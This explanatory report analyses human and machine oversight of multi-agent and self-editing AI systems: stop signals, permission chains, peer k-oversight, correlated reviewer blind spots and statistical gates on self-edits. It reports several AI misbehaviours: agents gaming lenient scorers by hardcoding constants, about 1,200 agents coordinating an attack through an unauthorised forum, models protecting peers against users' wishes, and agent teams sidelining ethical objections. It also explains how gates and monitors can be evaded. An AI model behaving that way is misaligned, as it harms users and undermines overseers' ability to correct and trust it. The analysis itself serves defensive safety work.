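Even if the incentive is strong, it gives control to the main agent instead of people. An agent that wants to redirect its subagents has a reason to make them obey it, and people can stop Holtman's stoppable subagent only through the main agent. In the simulation, the two agents with the full correction pass on the signal only after someone presses the stop button. The signal takes a step to arrive, so a stoppable line builds 10 more petrol cars in the meantime. If the main agent had crashed, or people had switched it off completely, it would send no signal. A stop command at the software company should therefore go directly to every helper, through the software that runs them.

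### Knowing which creations are unsafe

Hudson extends the corrigibility transformation to agents that create other agents. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives its holder a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition refers to itself so that it covers every generation. If it required only that new agents be corrigible, a coding agent could launch a corrigible helper, which could then launch another helper that resists shutdown.

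Hudson starts by assuming a known set of actions, $\mathcal{A}_{NRC}$, that create agents without this property, so designers know which actions to discourage. But most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a particular launch belongs to that set, which requires knowing how the new agent will respond to correction and what it will create in turn. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can answer such questions for every program.

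Failing to list an unsafe helper as unsafe is a more serious mistake than wrongly listing a harmless one, because the unsafe helper can create others, while banning a harmless one loses designers some convenience. This favours listing the helpers an agent may create and forbidding all others until a person has reviewed them.

*Claude Managed Agents X* (Hightower, 2026) describes a commercial Anthropic service in which a coordinating agent delegates to specialist agents that developers have built beforehand. The specialists cannot delegate further, and all their requests come back to a single stream. Because delegation is only one level deep, developers can check recursive corrigibility by examining one roster of specialists instead of a tree of agents that may not exist yet. The roster determines which kinds of specialists the coordinator can use, but not what instructions it will give them.

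### Asking an agent that has wider permissions

Suppose the company forbids the coding agent to edit the settings file but allows a maintenance helper to do so. The coding agent asks the helper to remove settings that slow down releases, and the helper deletes the approval rule. Both agents have stayed within their permissions. Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of a program that lacks it.

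The mistake is to check only the agent that acts. Let $P(a)$ be the set of actions that agent $a$ may take without approval, and suppose agent $A$ can instruct $B$, which can instruct $C$. If the gate checks only the last agent in the chain, then $A$ can bring about anything in

$$P(A) \cup P(B) \cup P(C)$$

which grows with each agent that joins. To stop $A$ from gaining permissions this way, the gate must let an action through without approval only if it is in

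$$P(A) \cap P(B) \cap P(C)$$

which can only shrink. If the coding agent may edit code and run tests, and the helper may edit code and settings, they can do all three under the first rule. Under the second, a request from the coding agent can lead only to edits to the code. The person who started the task belongs in the chain too, since otherwise an intern could get an agent to do what the company doesn't let interns do.

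In some systems, such as Anthropic's Claude apps, an action can be allowed, blocked or sent for approval. The rule for a chain is to apply the strictest setting that any member has for that action. For example, if the coding agent needs approval to edit the settings file and the helper is always allowed to edit it, the helper needs approval when it makes the edit for the coding agent.

The strictest-setting rule makes it harder for agents to specialise. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes agents with their own credentials, tools and roles, including a release manager that one engineering team added as its projects grew. Under the rule, a coding agent that needs approval to publish also needs it to ask the release manager to publish. This is inconvenient, but the request goes to a person who can see which agent wants the release and which will carry it out.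 If the company wants the release manager to decide instead, it is using that agent as a machine gate and should protect the release manager's instructions from the coding agent, as it would for any other gate.

The rule also depends on knowing who is in the chain. Agents influence one another through notes, task lists and shared files as well as direct orders, and the software may record none of these as delegation. Infobae's news report *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research into an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unauthorised forum. When agents on the forum worked out how to carry out the attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined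 in. Nobody had delegated the attack to them, so a record of delegations would not have shown the chain.

Giving every agent the same narrow permissions avoids the need to trace influence. If $P(A) = P(B)$, the union and the intersection are the same, and an agent gains no new permissions by asking another to act. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of agents at Anthropic that worked under nearly these conditions. One lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had the same tools and ran in its own sandbox, an isolated environment, without internet access. A classifier checked every agent's shell commands and file edits before they ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all actions. Tracing influence would have been very hard because the agents shared tasks and notes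 through a database, but the limits did not depend on it.

Giving every agent the same permissions suits a team whose agents all do the same kind of work. In a company whose agents handle payments, code and customer messages, equal permissions would give most of them too much access, so the company still has to check chains of agents that direct one another.

### Dividing a task can hide the harm

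A lead agent can also split a harmful job into parts that look harmless. Holtman's engine line is a simple example, because an engine on its own is not a petrol car. A gate that checks each helper's action separately may approve every part of a job it would have blocked as a whole.

Infobae reports evidence that this can happen without any intention to hide it. Researchers at Anthropic and the research training programme MATS compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 simulated tasks, ten in business consulting and two in software. In every task, the teams did better on the commercial goal and worse on ethics. In one, a bank wanted ways to increase its profit margins on new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending. The team designed a strategy aimed at customers in low-income areas. On scales from 0 to 1, the single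 agent scored 0.1 for business results and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

The researchers attribute this largely to the division of labour. Agents assigned to search for information or calculate projections concentrated on those tasks and did not consider the whole problem. Some also ignored emails from the agents that raised ethical concerns, or left those agents out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two older models, so its size depends on the model. But a developer whose tests show that one agent objects to harmful work cannot assume that a team of the same agents will object. The reviewer at a human approval gate therefore needs to see the overall plan as well as the individual action.

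### An approval that arrives second-hand

Suppose the coding agent tells the release manager, "The manager has approved this release." The release manager could have received the same sentence in its instructions if nobody had approved anything, because an approval that an agent passes on is only a report that someone gave one.

An agent can wrongly report that a manager approved a release without being dishonest. The manager may have approved an earlier version, or asked for faster releases in general, and an agent may then have summarised that as permission for this release. Each further agent that relays the approval adds another chance of a mistake. If each of four agents independently has a 95% chance of passing on the exact scope of an approval, the chance that all four do so is $0.95^4$, or about 81%.

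*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several people share something, such as a budget or a group food order. Results were worse in all four when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The agents sometimes overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, although how often depended heavily on the model and the setting. For food orders, blocking agents from placing an order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again.

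The same kind of enforced check can handle relayed approvals. The gate should look up the approval in a record that only the person's own approval screen can write to, and ignore what agents say about it. The record should identify the exact version of the release, so that the approval cannot apply to a later one. Agents may still pass a reference number down the chain, because a false number will not match any record.

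Holtman proposed similar protection for the stop button. An operations centre regularly sends the agent a message permitting it to continue, signed with a cryptographic key that the agent doesn't have. The agent treats a missing message as a stop command. To fake permission, it would have to break the encryption or steal the key, and Holtman's aim is to make both take more effort than they are worth. A signed approval likewise proves only that someone with the key approved the release, so it adds very little protection if the company stores the key where its agents can read it. Even with a secure key, the person may have approved a request without understanding it, because the coding agent may have described it misleadingly.

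### Peer k-oversight

If agents also do the reviewing, it matters how many of them would have to fail before harm occurs. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives a precise way to count them. It models a joint decision as a series of steps, each controlled by at most one agent, in which some final outcomes are harmful. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way there, it had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A decision process ensures peer $k$-oversight if every harmful outcome that can occur has at least $k$ different agents responsible for it.

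One example has six factories and three lakes. The factories take turns, and each must dump its waste into one of the two lakes next to it. Each lake borders four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump waste there. If one AI agent makes all six decisions, it can always spread the waste evenly. It is therefore responsible whenever fish die, which is called one-oversight.

The company then divides the decisions among three agents. Red controls factories 1 and 4, Amber controls 2 and 5, and Green controls 3 and 6. After the first three factories have dumped their waste, there are two possibilities:

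- Each lake has received one load. Only two of the remaining factories border any one lake, so no lake can reach four loads and the fish are safe.
- One lake has received two loads. Its fish die only if both of the remaining factories on its shore dump there too. Different agents control those two factories, so either agent could save the fish without the other's help.

Two agents are therefore responsible whenever fish die, which is two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov show that two agents are enough to achieve this if one controls the first three factories and the other the last three. Their main theorem is the general result that if any division of the decisions achieves $k$-oversight, some division among only $k$ agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

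Mohsen and Naumov present two-oversight as a defence against one rogue agent, and $(k+1)$-oversight as a defence against $k$ rogue agents that collude. If at least $k+1$ agents are responsible for each harmful outcome and only $k$ are colluding, at least one honest agent could have prevented the harm on its own. The defence works if that agent recognises its opportunity and uses it.

By this count, the level of oversight depends on the voting rule. Suppose the coding agent submits a release and three reviewing agents vote in turn. If any one of them can block it, all three are responsible for a harmful release, and so is the coding agent, because it could have submitted nothing. This gives four-oversight, which can withstand three colluding agents. If two approvals are enough, the other two reviewers can outvote one who votes no. When the first two reviewers both approve a harmful release,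 no reviewer had a sure way to prevent it, so only the coding agent is responsible. Adding reviewers under a majority rule does not change this.

The definition is strict about majorities because it counts only what an agent can guarantee alone. Two honest reviewers who both vote no will still block the release under the majority rule. But other evidence weighs against letting reviewing agents settle on a joint opinion. In a study from Emory and Stanford universities, described by Infobae, teams of agents performed worse than their most capable member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The teams tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Letting any one reviewer block a release preserves the expert's objection, but it also lets one faulty reviewer hold up every release, so a person has to be able to overrule a block.

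### When reviewers miss the same faults

Peer $k$-oversight counts agents that could prevent harm, and assumes they know which outcomes are harmful. It treats three copies of the same model as three agents. If all the copies miss the same fault, they have no reason to block the release, even though they could.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and any one of them can block a release. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a fault only $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of the time. Now suppose that 8% of faults fall in a blind spot that all three share. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, made up of the 8% in the blind spot and another 2% at random. The share of faults that all three miss is then

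$$0.08 + 0.92 \times \left(\frac{0.02}{0.92}\right)^3 \approx 0.08$$

Out of 1,000 faults, about 80 get past all three reviewers instead of 1. The company could not detect the difference by testing each reviewer separately, because each has a 10% error rate in both cases.

| Reviewers | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed with a shared 8% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
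| Two | 1% | 8.04% |
| Three | 0.1% | 8.00% |
| Three, plus one of a different kind that misses 20% of all faults | 0.02% | 1.6% |

More copies of the same reviewer cannot bring the rate below 8%. Adding a fourth reviewer that is half as good, but whose mistakes are independent of the others', brings it down to 1.6%. That reviewer could be a different model, a test suite or a person. The calculation assumes complete independence, which is unlikely because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A person who reads only the agents' summary may also miss what the agents missed.

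Reviewing agents can also share a motive to approve another agent's work, because models sometimes protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, found that all eight models in the study acted to protect another model against their users' wishes, at rates of up to 99% in the scenarios tested. Those rates are weak evidence of how often a reviewer would pass a faulty release. But the models were more protective of peers that had been cooperative in the past, which is a reason not to tell a reviewing agent which agent wrote a change or how the two have worked together.

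### Why companies use agent reviewers anyway

The main argument for agent reviewers is that agents can take far more actions than people can review. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 28,700 agent-hours. If each had taken one action per minute, that would be about 1.7 million actions. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to review a run that took just over a day. Without a machine gate on every action, people could realistically have checked only a small sample or nothing.

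That project was unusually well suited to machine review because the agents wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In Anthropic's earlier proof of the same theorem, agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. A bad intermediate statement could waste time, but it could not make a false proof pass, because Lean checked the whole argument. The only thing Lean could not check was whether the final statement was the one people wanted, and a person had written that statement.

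Ordinary software has no such checker. Tests cover some of what customers need, and reviewing agents have to judge the rest. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Ship, a service in which agents review and approve code changes. Spargo (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that one of the service's agents fixes failed tests and conflicting edits but cannot approve or merge changes. A separate agent can approve changes without a person if the organisation's policy allows it. At Anthropic, changes to written instructions may need no human approval, while the riskiest changes may need approval from two people.

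When one agent makes a fix and another approves it, the second can stop a bad change, provided that the first can't control the second. That condition may not hold in the common "Doer-Verifier" pattern, in which one agent does a task and another checks it. Anthropic's guide to human-agent teams recommends this pattern and suggests telling the first agent to use a verifier as part of the task. If the first agent also writes the verifier's instructions, it can leave out the thing that needs checking. The verifier will still catch many ordinary mistakes, but it can't be relied on as an independent approval gate.

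### Where a person has to enter the chain

Reviewing agents can check one another, but someone has to choose the last reviewer and write its instructions, and giving that job to another agent only makes the chain longer. A person must therefore approve the choice of reviewing models, their instructions and the voting rule, even if the reviewers then handle thousands of changes alone. In Claude Ship, the approval policy is a file stored with the code. A change to that file can decide how every later change gets approved, so it should always go to a person, however small the edit looks.

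People also have to say what counts as harm. Mohsen and Naumov's model takes the set of harmful outcomes as given, as the Lean proof took its final theorem as given. In the bank example, a team of reviewers that judged the lending strategy only by its profit could have approved it unanimously.

During a task, agents should need a person's approval for anything that no one has already authorised. This includes launching a helper that is not on the approved roster and taking an action outside the permissions shared by every agent in the chain. The gate should show the person the original request, the agents it passed through and the exact effect of the launch or action, because a summary from the lead agent would be another second-hand report. If other agents try to override a reviewing agent's objection, that objection should also go to a person.

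Even this may produce more questions than people can answer. Anthropic's guide treats human attention as scarce, and describes teams in which one agent's only job is to batch messages and decide which are important enough for people to see. Such an agent can hold back the most important request by mistake. This delays a release if the gate blocks the action until a person's approval is recorded, but if the gate treats silence as consent, the sorting agent in effect approves any request it holds back.

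## Gates on self-modification outside the agent's reach

An agent that edits itself can propose changes faster than people can read them. In most working self-editing systems, the protected core therefore tests each change the agent proposes, and only changes that pass become permanent. Some designs also send a few of them to a person.

Suppose the coding agent at the software company wants to add a line to its own instructions that tells it to run only the fastest tests before a release. The protected core could run a set of old jobs with and without the new line, and keep the line only if the results with it are at least as good. A gate like this relies on measurement because we can rarely prove that a change is good, so measurement errors can lead it to accept bad changes or reject good ones.

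### The Infinity Machine's gate

The Infinity Machine, which Ganesan split into an editable genome and a protected kernel, searches for better solutions to problems that a program can check, such as finding smaller quantum circuits. It can also rewrite its genome, which includes a playbook of lessons from earlier runs. An edit to the genome goes through six steps:

1. A meta agent, a language model with the job of improving the system, reads the records of recent runs and looks for weaknesses. Its own instructions belong to the genome, so it can propose edits to them too.
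2. It proposes one edit and states the evidence for it, the cause of the problem and the results it expects to improve.
3. The kernel checks the files. The edit may touch at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and every kernel file must stay identical to the last byte.
4. The kernel runs the current and edited versions on three "held-in" tasks, such as planning a short route through many points, and on two "held-out" tasks, which test whether an improvement carries over to other work. It rejects the edit if the score on either set, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.03. This band allows for random variation.
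5. The kernel also rejects the edit if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run.
6. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it. Any other edit that has passed takes effect.

Holding back the largest improvements makes sense because a sudden jump in score can be a sign of a loophole. In one of Ganesan's tasks, agents had to build the smallest neural network that could add two 10-digit numbers. One session cut the network from five adjustable numbers to one in two and a half minutes by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scoring program did not count. Agents exploited lenient scoring in four incidents, and in two of them they openly described the exploit in their reports.

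Only one edit that the system wrote for itself reached the gate. It added four lessons to the playbook, such as checking earlier runs' attempts before starting a new search.

| | Current version | With the four lessons | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-in score | 0.927 | 0.944 | at least 0.897 |
| Held-out score | 1.000 | 1.000 | at least 0.970 |
| Cost of the test runs | \$2.72 | \$5.50 | at most \$4.08 |

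The edit passed on both scores but cost 2.02 times as much, so the kernel rejected it. Ganesan notes that a gain of 0.017 from a single run per task is within the noise. The original genome produced every discovery in the paper, so there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

Ganesan calls whether such a gain is worth twice the cost a policy question for a human. In practice, a fixed limit settled it without a human decision. The rule that triggers human review at a gain of 0.3 could not have applied either. Scores stop at 1, so an edit could have gained at most 0.073 on the held-in tasks and nothing on the held-out ones.

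That rule also depends entirely on the score. If the coding agent edited itself to leave failed tests out of its release notes, the scores might not change, and the edit would take effect without a person seeing it.

### When machine checks replace approval of the scoring program

Whoever writes the scoring program decides what counts as an improvement. In its normal mode, the Infinity Machine does not use a scoring program that an agent has proposed until a person approves it. Its autonomous mode starts from a goal in plain text and needs no human step after that. An agent chooses the problem and writes the scoring program, and three machine checks replace the person's approval:

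- **Calibration.** The kernel runs the scoring program on examples with known results. The program has to reproduce the values of the valid examples and reject the invalid ones.
- **Audit.** A fresh agent checks that the problem is still open and tries to build invalid solutions that the program would accept. The kernel then runs the program on each of them.
- **Blind re-check.** After the search, another agent, which has never seen the scoring program, writes its own checker from the problem statement and tests the best solution.

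Ganesan ran this mode three times, at a total cost of \$27.42. In the first run, the system chose a problem about error-correcting codes, in which the aim is to find as many 16-bit words as possible that remain distinguishable after each loses two bits. The agent that wrote the task gave the record as 215 words. The auditing agent found a 223-word code on a public leaderboard, downloaded it and confirmed that it was valid. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a published code and reported it as a new record. After the correction, the search only tied the record.

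The second run went wrong in a way that no check caught. Its subject was sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that put any input of a given size in order. Shorter lists are better, and the record for 31 inputs is 180 comparisons. The agent that wrote the task entered the score range as 186 to 175, intending 175 to be the best result. But the kernel gives a score of 1 to the first number in the range and 0 to the second, so a network with $n$ comparisons scored

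$$\frac{n - 175}{186 - 175}$$

A mediocre network with 186 comparisons therefore scored 1, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The search would have ranked a new record below worse networks, and the final report would have left it out because it covers only the highest-scoring solution.

Calibration compared the values of the examples but not the order of their scores. The auditing agent gave the record's score as 0.545, which would have been correct if the range had not been reversed. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this number did not match 0.455, but did not find out why. The blind re-check correctly confirmed that the best network sorted every input, but this had no bearing on the error. The mistake did no harm only because the search never found a network with 179 comparisons.

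Human approval would not have guaranteed a better result. Ganesan made the same mistake by hand in a chip-design task, though he cancelled that run before any agent had started work. The three checks tested whether the scoring program accepted the right solutions, but not whether it scored better ones higher. Favoring better solutions is the goal of the whole search, and no person had yet confirmed that the program did so. Ganesan proposes checking that better examples receive higher scores, which a program can do easily once someone thinks of it.

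### Edits that fix one thing and break another

Ganesan's gate handled one edit, too few to show what kinds of changes agents tend to propose. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected more than two thousand edits in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. In their system, an evaluator watches an agent's progress and posts a notice when the work stalls or gets worse. The agent can then write a rule for itself, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The rule is tested, and a gate outside the agent's reach decides whether to keep it.

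The gate replays up to five earlier sessions with the new rule in force. Up to three are sessions in which the agent failed in the way the rule should fix. Up to two are protected cases, which record work that went well. Let $\Delta_j(s)$ be the change in score on measure $j$ in session $s$, with scores from 0 to 1. The rule becomes permanent if

$$\Delta_{\text{target}}(s) \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failed session } s$$

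$$\Delta_j(s) > -0.05 \ \text{ for every replayed session } s \text{ and every measure } j$$

A large improvement on the target cannot make up for a loss of 0.05 anywhere else.

The experiment consisted of 16 pairs of runs, covering four models and four sets of tasks. In each pair, the same model did the same tasks in the same order, once with the harness and once without it. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and 1,244 of them became permanent. Replays led to 420 acceptances and 383 rejections.

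Of the 383 rejected rules, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that had worked. In one case, the task-completion score fell by 0.60. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211 along with the 420 good rules, so a third of the rules it accepted would have caused known damage. The real share could be higher, because the actual gate checks at most two protected cases and does not select the ones most relevant to the rule.

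This is good evidence that agents' proposals need an outside test, but there is weaker evidence that the test makes agents better. The average score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. In the larger of those two comparisons, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues never ran a version that accepted every rule immediately, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the gate and how much from the rules. With the harness, total costs were 1.72 times those of the plain agent, and runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

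Some tasks cannot be replayed because testing each rule would require rebuilding a whole computer environment. For those tasks, the gate checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes rarer. This test includes no protected cases. If there is no earlier history, it also counts the failure as having happened every time before, which makes an improvement easy to show. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that could not be replayed, the gate rejected no rules in four runs. The rules may all have been harmless, but the test was too lenient to detect harmful ones.

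Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent is not adversarial. The agent's tools cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the saved sessions or the record of decisions. But the design does not defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator, stores its new behaviour outside the rule files, or writes a rule whose harm none of the measures detect. An agent can do some of these things without hostile intent. If the coding agent leaves itself a note about faster releases in a shared file, the note may shape its later sessions without becoming a rule that the gate can test.

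The trial is another weakness, because a new rule can affect live work before the gate accepts or rejects it. This hardly matters for a rule about how to phrase a search, but a rule that small releases need no approval could cause harm during the trial. A design like this therefore still needs a separate gate on irreversible actions.

### Drift through small changes

A gate can apply its criteria correctly to every edit while the agent gets worse over time. In one of the runs by Tayebati and colleagues, the agent with the harness scored 0.017 higher than the plain agent in the first quarter of the tasks and 0.016 lower in the last. Over the same period, the average number of rules in force rose from 13 to 70, and every rule had passed the gate. The rules may have conflicted with one another or taken up too much of the model's attention, but the data do not show which.

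The harness has a second test for this problem that replays saved sessions under all the current rules together. It could not have detected the decline, because it fails a set of rules only if some saved case loses at least 0.05. The loss here was smaller and spread over many tasks, most of which the test never replays.

The arithmetic of drift is simple. Suppose a gate lets an edit lower the score by up to 0.03 and compares each version only with the one before it. An agent that starts at 0.90 can then fall to

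$$0.90 - 10 \times 0.03 = 0.60$$

in ten edits, without any of them breaking the rule. If the gate compared each version with the original instead, the second such edit would fail, because the total loss would be 0.06. The Infinity Machine has a band of this size and compares an edit with the current version. But its settings also list a minimum gain of 0, which may rule out a run of losses, and a single gated edit could not show whether it does.

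The system described in *HarnessX* (2026) did drift in this way. Its language models study records of an agent's work and edit the agent's harness, and a final gate rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it had previously solved. One experiment used simulated customer conversations for a telecom company, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Five consecutive edits each added a reminder to follow some rule. The agent's compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. A sixth reminder also passed the gate, and compliance fell to 80.7%. The system recovered two rounds later by replacing the reminders with a different kind of edit.

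The gate missed the decline because of how it measured success. The agent attempted each task twice, and the task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded. Suppose an edit lowers the agent's chance of success on a task from 95% to 70% per attempt. The chance of at least one success in two attempts falls much less:

$$1 - 0.05^2 = 99.75\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.30^2 = 91\%$$

Nine times out of ten, the task still counts as solved, so the gate detects no loss. Further edits can then reduce the agent's performance on the same task until it fails outright.

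The decline was larger on GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. The success rate peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and fell to 49.5% by the fifteenth. The remedy was to keep several versions of the harness and send each question to the version with the best record on similar questions. An edit that improved results on some questions but worsened them on others became a new version instead of changing the one used for every question. The success rate then reached 87.4% and did not decline.

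### Gates that stay valid over many edits

Bad edits can also pass by luck. Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of accepting a worthless edit. If an agent proposes 100 worthless edits, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. The error rate rises if the gate checks the results after every test task and accepts an edit as soon as it seems good, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. An ordinary statistical test has its stated error rate only if the number of measurements is fixed in advance.

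An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop. *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, uses this idea to relax Schmidhuber's requirement that a machine prove each rewrite useful. Its gate accepts strong statistical evidence instead. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this gate and applies it to edits of an agent's harness.

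Both designs have an error budget $\delta_0$, which is the highest acceptable chance of ever accepting a bad edit. The gate spends part of the budget on each test. In Sengupta's version, the $k$-th test may use

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}$$

where the constant $Z$ makes all the shares add up to $\delta_0$, even over an endless series of tests. With a budget of 5%, the first test may have an error rate of about 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. The standard becomes stricter as the agent makes more attempts, so it cannot succeed merely by trying often enough. But the evidence also becomes more expensive. To detect a gain of the same size, the tenth test needs roughly 2.4 times as many measurements as the first.

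For each test, Sengupta runs the current and edited versions on the same tasks with matching random choices, so that differences in luck largely cancel out. The gate accepts the edit if

$$L_k - \varepsilon W \ge -\tau$$

Here $L_k$ is a cautious estimate of the gain, the lower end of its confidence range at error rate $\delta_k$. $W$ measures how far apart the two versions' scores are, and $\varepsilon$ reflects how strongly an edit changes the conditions under which the gate evaluates it. For example, a coding agent that becomes faster might receive harder jobs, so results on the old jobs would no longer reliably indicate its performance. $\tau$ is the loss the gate allows. If the evidence is insufficient, the current version stays in place.

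*SGM* offers a guarantee against drift. If each test is valid and the objective is fixed, the budget limits the chance that any accepted edit is not an improvement. Under some further conditions, the accepted versions will also, with high probability, never get worse by that objective. Sengupta's tolerance weakens this protection because the gate compares each edit with the version just before it, so with $\tau = 0.03$, ten certified edits could again lose a total of 0.3.

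Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has shown that the separately established statistical results still hold when the agent under test also proposes the edits and generates the data. Such an agent might exploit whatever slack the tests leave. The correction for changed conditions requires a known limit on $\varepsilon$, and part of the method for handling unstable results is only a cautious rule of thumb. The gate may also refuse every edit indefinitely, because it is designed to put safety before progress.

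The gate has also had little testing. Sengupta tested the wider system on 52 software problems. With each of two strong models, it solved four or five more than a comparison version did, but those live runs left out the gate on harness edits because it took too long. *SGM* adds that an error rate means little without knowing how serious the errors are and how many useful edits the gate rejects. An edit that lowers a benchmark score by a fraction of a point and an edit that removes the approval rule for publishing would each count as one error.

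### Archives and review panels

A system can also limit drift by keeping all its earlier versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-editing coding agent from 2025, keeps an archive of variants and tests each one on coding tasks. When choosing which to modify next, it favours variants that score well and have few descendants. New variants join the archive without replacing their parents, so the search can return to an older version if a line of edits turns out badly.

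In that system, a fixed procedure written by people works out what the agent should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too, so the system can change how it improves itself. Their agents developed useful additions, such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance, which still helped when the researchers moved the agents to a different field. But in the main experiments, the researchers kept the evaluation of each variant and the rule for choosing parents fixed. They fixed the rule to isolate the effect of the edits. Fixing the evaluation also kept the agents from changing their own scores.

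More recent work has concentrated on making better proposals. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets an agent compare its failures on several tasks, or compare its own attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. Edits to the harness alone raised a fairly small open model from 50.8% to 93.3% on a coding benchmark. A jump of that size in a single edit would trigger the Infinity Machine's human review. But the threshold applies to each edit separately, so ten edits that each gained about four points would not trigger it, and losses can accumulate unreviewed in the same way.

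Ouroboros, a self-editing agent that Razzhigaev and colleagues have run in public, relies on reviewers more than on scores. A program takes a digital fingerprint of each proposed change, a panel of language models reviews the change, and the program checks the fingerprint again before saving the change. If the agent alters the change during the review, the fingerprints differ and the process stops. The owner chooses one of three modes. The first permits no edits to the agent's own code, the second permits only ordinary edits, and the third also permits edits to protected files if the reviewers approve.

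By August 2026, the public copy had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself and saved 1,085 changes. The panel had recently been blocking 63.5% of attempts, so it does not simply approve everything, but these counts cannot show whether it blocked the right changes. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. In one of the two review settings, no reviewer checks how a change affects the rest of the code.

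An agent that selects its own model provider can switch to a more capable model, or to one that refuses fewer requests, without any visible change in how people use it. The switch could look routine to a reviewer. Ouroboros therefore treats the choice of model as a configuration change that is logged for audit and goes through the operator's private channel.

### How seldom a person decided

In all these experiments, almost no edit waited for human approval.

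| System | What decides whether an edit persists | Human approval of individual edits |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity Machine | test scores and a cost limit | only for gains above 0.3, which no edit reached |
| Self-Healing Harness | replayed sessions, or the next few sessions | none |
| HarnessX | a reviewing model and a regression test | none |
| Sengupta's anytime-valid gate | a paired statistical test | none |
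| Hyperagents and the Mendel Gödel Machine | scores on set tasks | none in the selection process |
| Ouroboros | a panel of models | none required, though the owner sets the mode and can stop the agent |

People contributed mostly by designing and repairing the systems. Ganesan reports that the operator's manual changes had the largest effect on the Infinity Machine. For example, after agents failed to improve on a mathematical record, the operator replaced the list of search strategies, and the next session beat the record. Such changes did not go through the gate. Zhang and colleagues mention human oversight among their safety precautions, but their process for choosing variants does not include a person's approval.

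These systems show that an automated outside test catches many harmful edits but misses gradual losses and mistakes in its own scoring. They provide very little evidence about human gates, and can't show whether a person would have caught what the tests missed, because people rarely had the chance to review the edits.

HarnessX describes a case where a person might have helped. An edit raised accuracy on GAIA from 74.8% to 79.6%, but part of the gain came from answers that exploited the format the scoring program expected. The system detected this only after the edit had taken effect. A review threshold of 0.3 would not have caught the edit either, because the gain was only 0.048.

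The other case is the sixth reminder in the telecom experiment. Before the gate accepted this edit, the reviewing model warned that all five previous edits were of the same kind. It approved the edit anyway, because most of the earlier predictions had come true and nobody had recorded any losses. The warning was recorded, but no rule required the system to show it to a person before the edit took effect.

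## Choosing which decisions go to a person

A reviewer can't read every edit and warning a self-editing system produces, so a gate needs a rule for which actions to hold for a human decision.

### A threshold for asking

Suppose an action is harmful with probability $p$, and a harmful action causes a loss of $L$. A reviewer catches a share $r$ of the harmful actions, and each question costs $c$ in reviewing time and delay. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is $pL$. If it asks, the company pays $c$ and still suffers the harm that the reviewer misses, for a total of $c + p(1-r)L$. Asking is cheaper when

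$$p \times L \times r > c$$

For example, a release by the coding agent might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of \$10,000. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful releases and each review costs \$2, then

$$0.001 \times \$10{,}000 \times 0.9 = \$9 > \$2$$

so the agent should ask. With the other values unchanged, a review would still pay if the reviewer caught only a quarter of harmful releases, but not if the possible loss were \$1,000. The figure of 90% is an assumption, and only experiments can show what reviewers really catch.

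The rule leaves out the cost of blocking harmless releases. If the reviewer blocks 1% of them, and each is worth \$500, the cost of asking the reviewer rises from \$2 to about \$7. At 2% it is about \$12, and the review then costs more than it saves.

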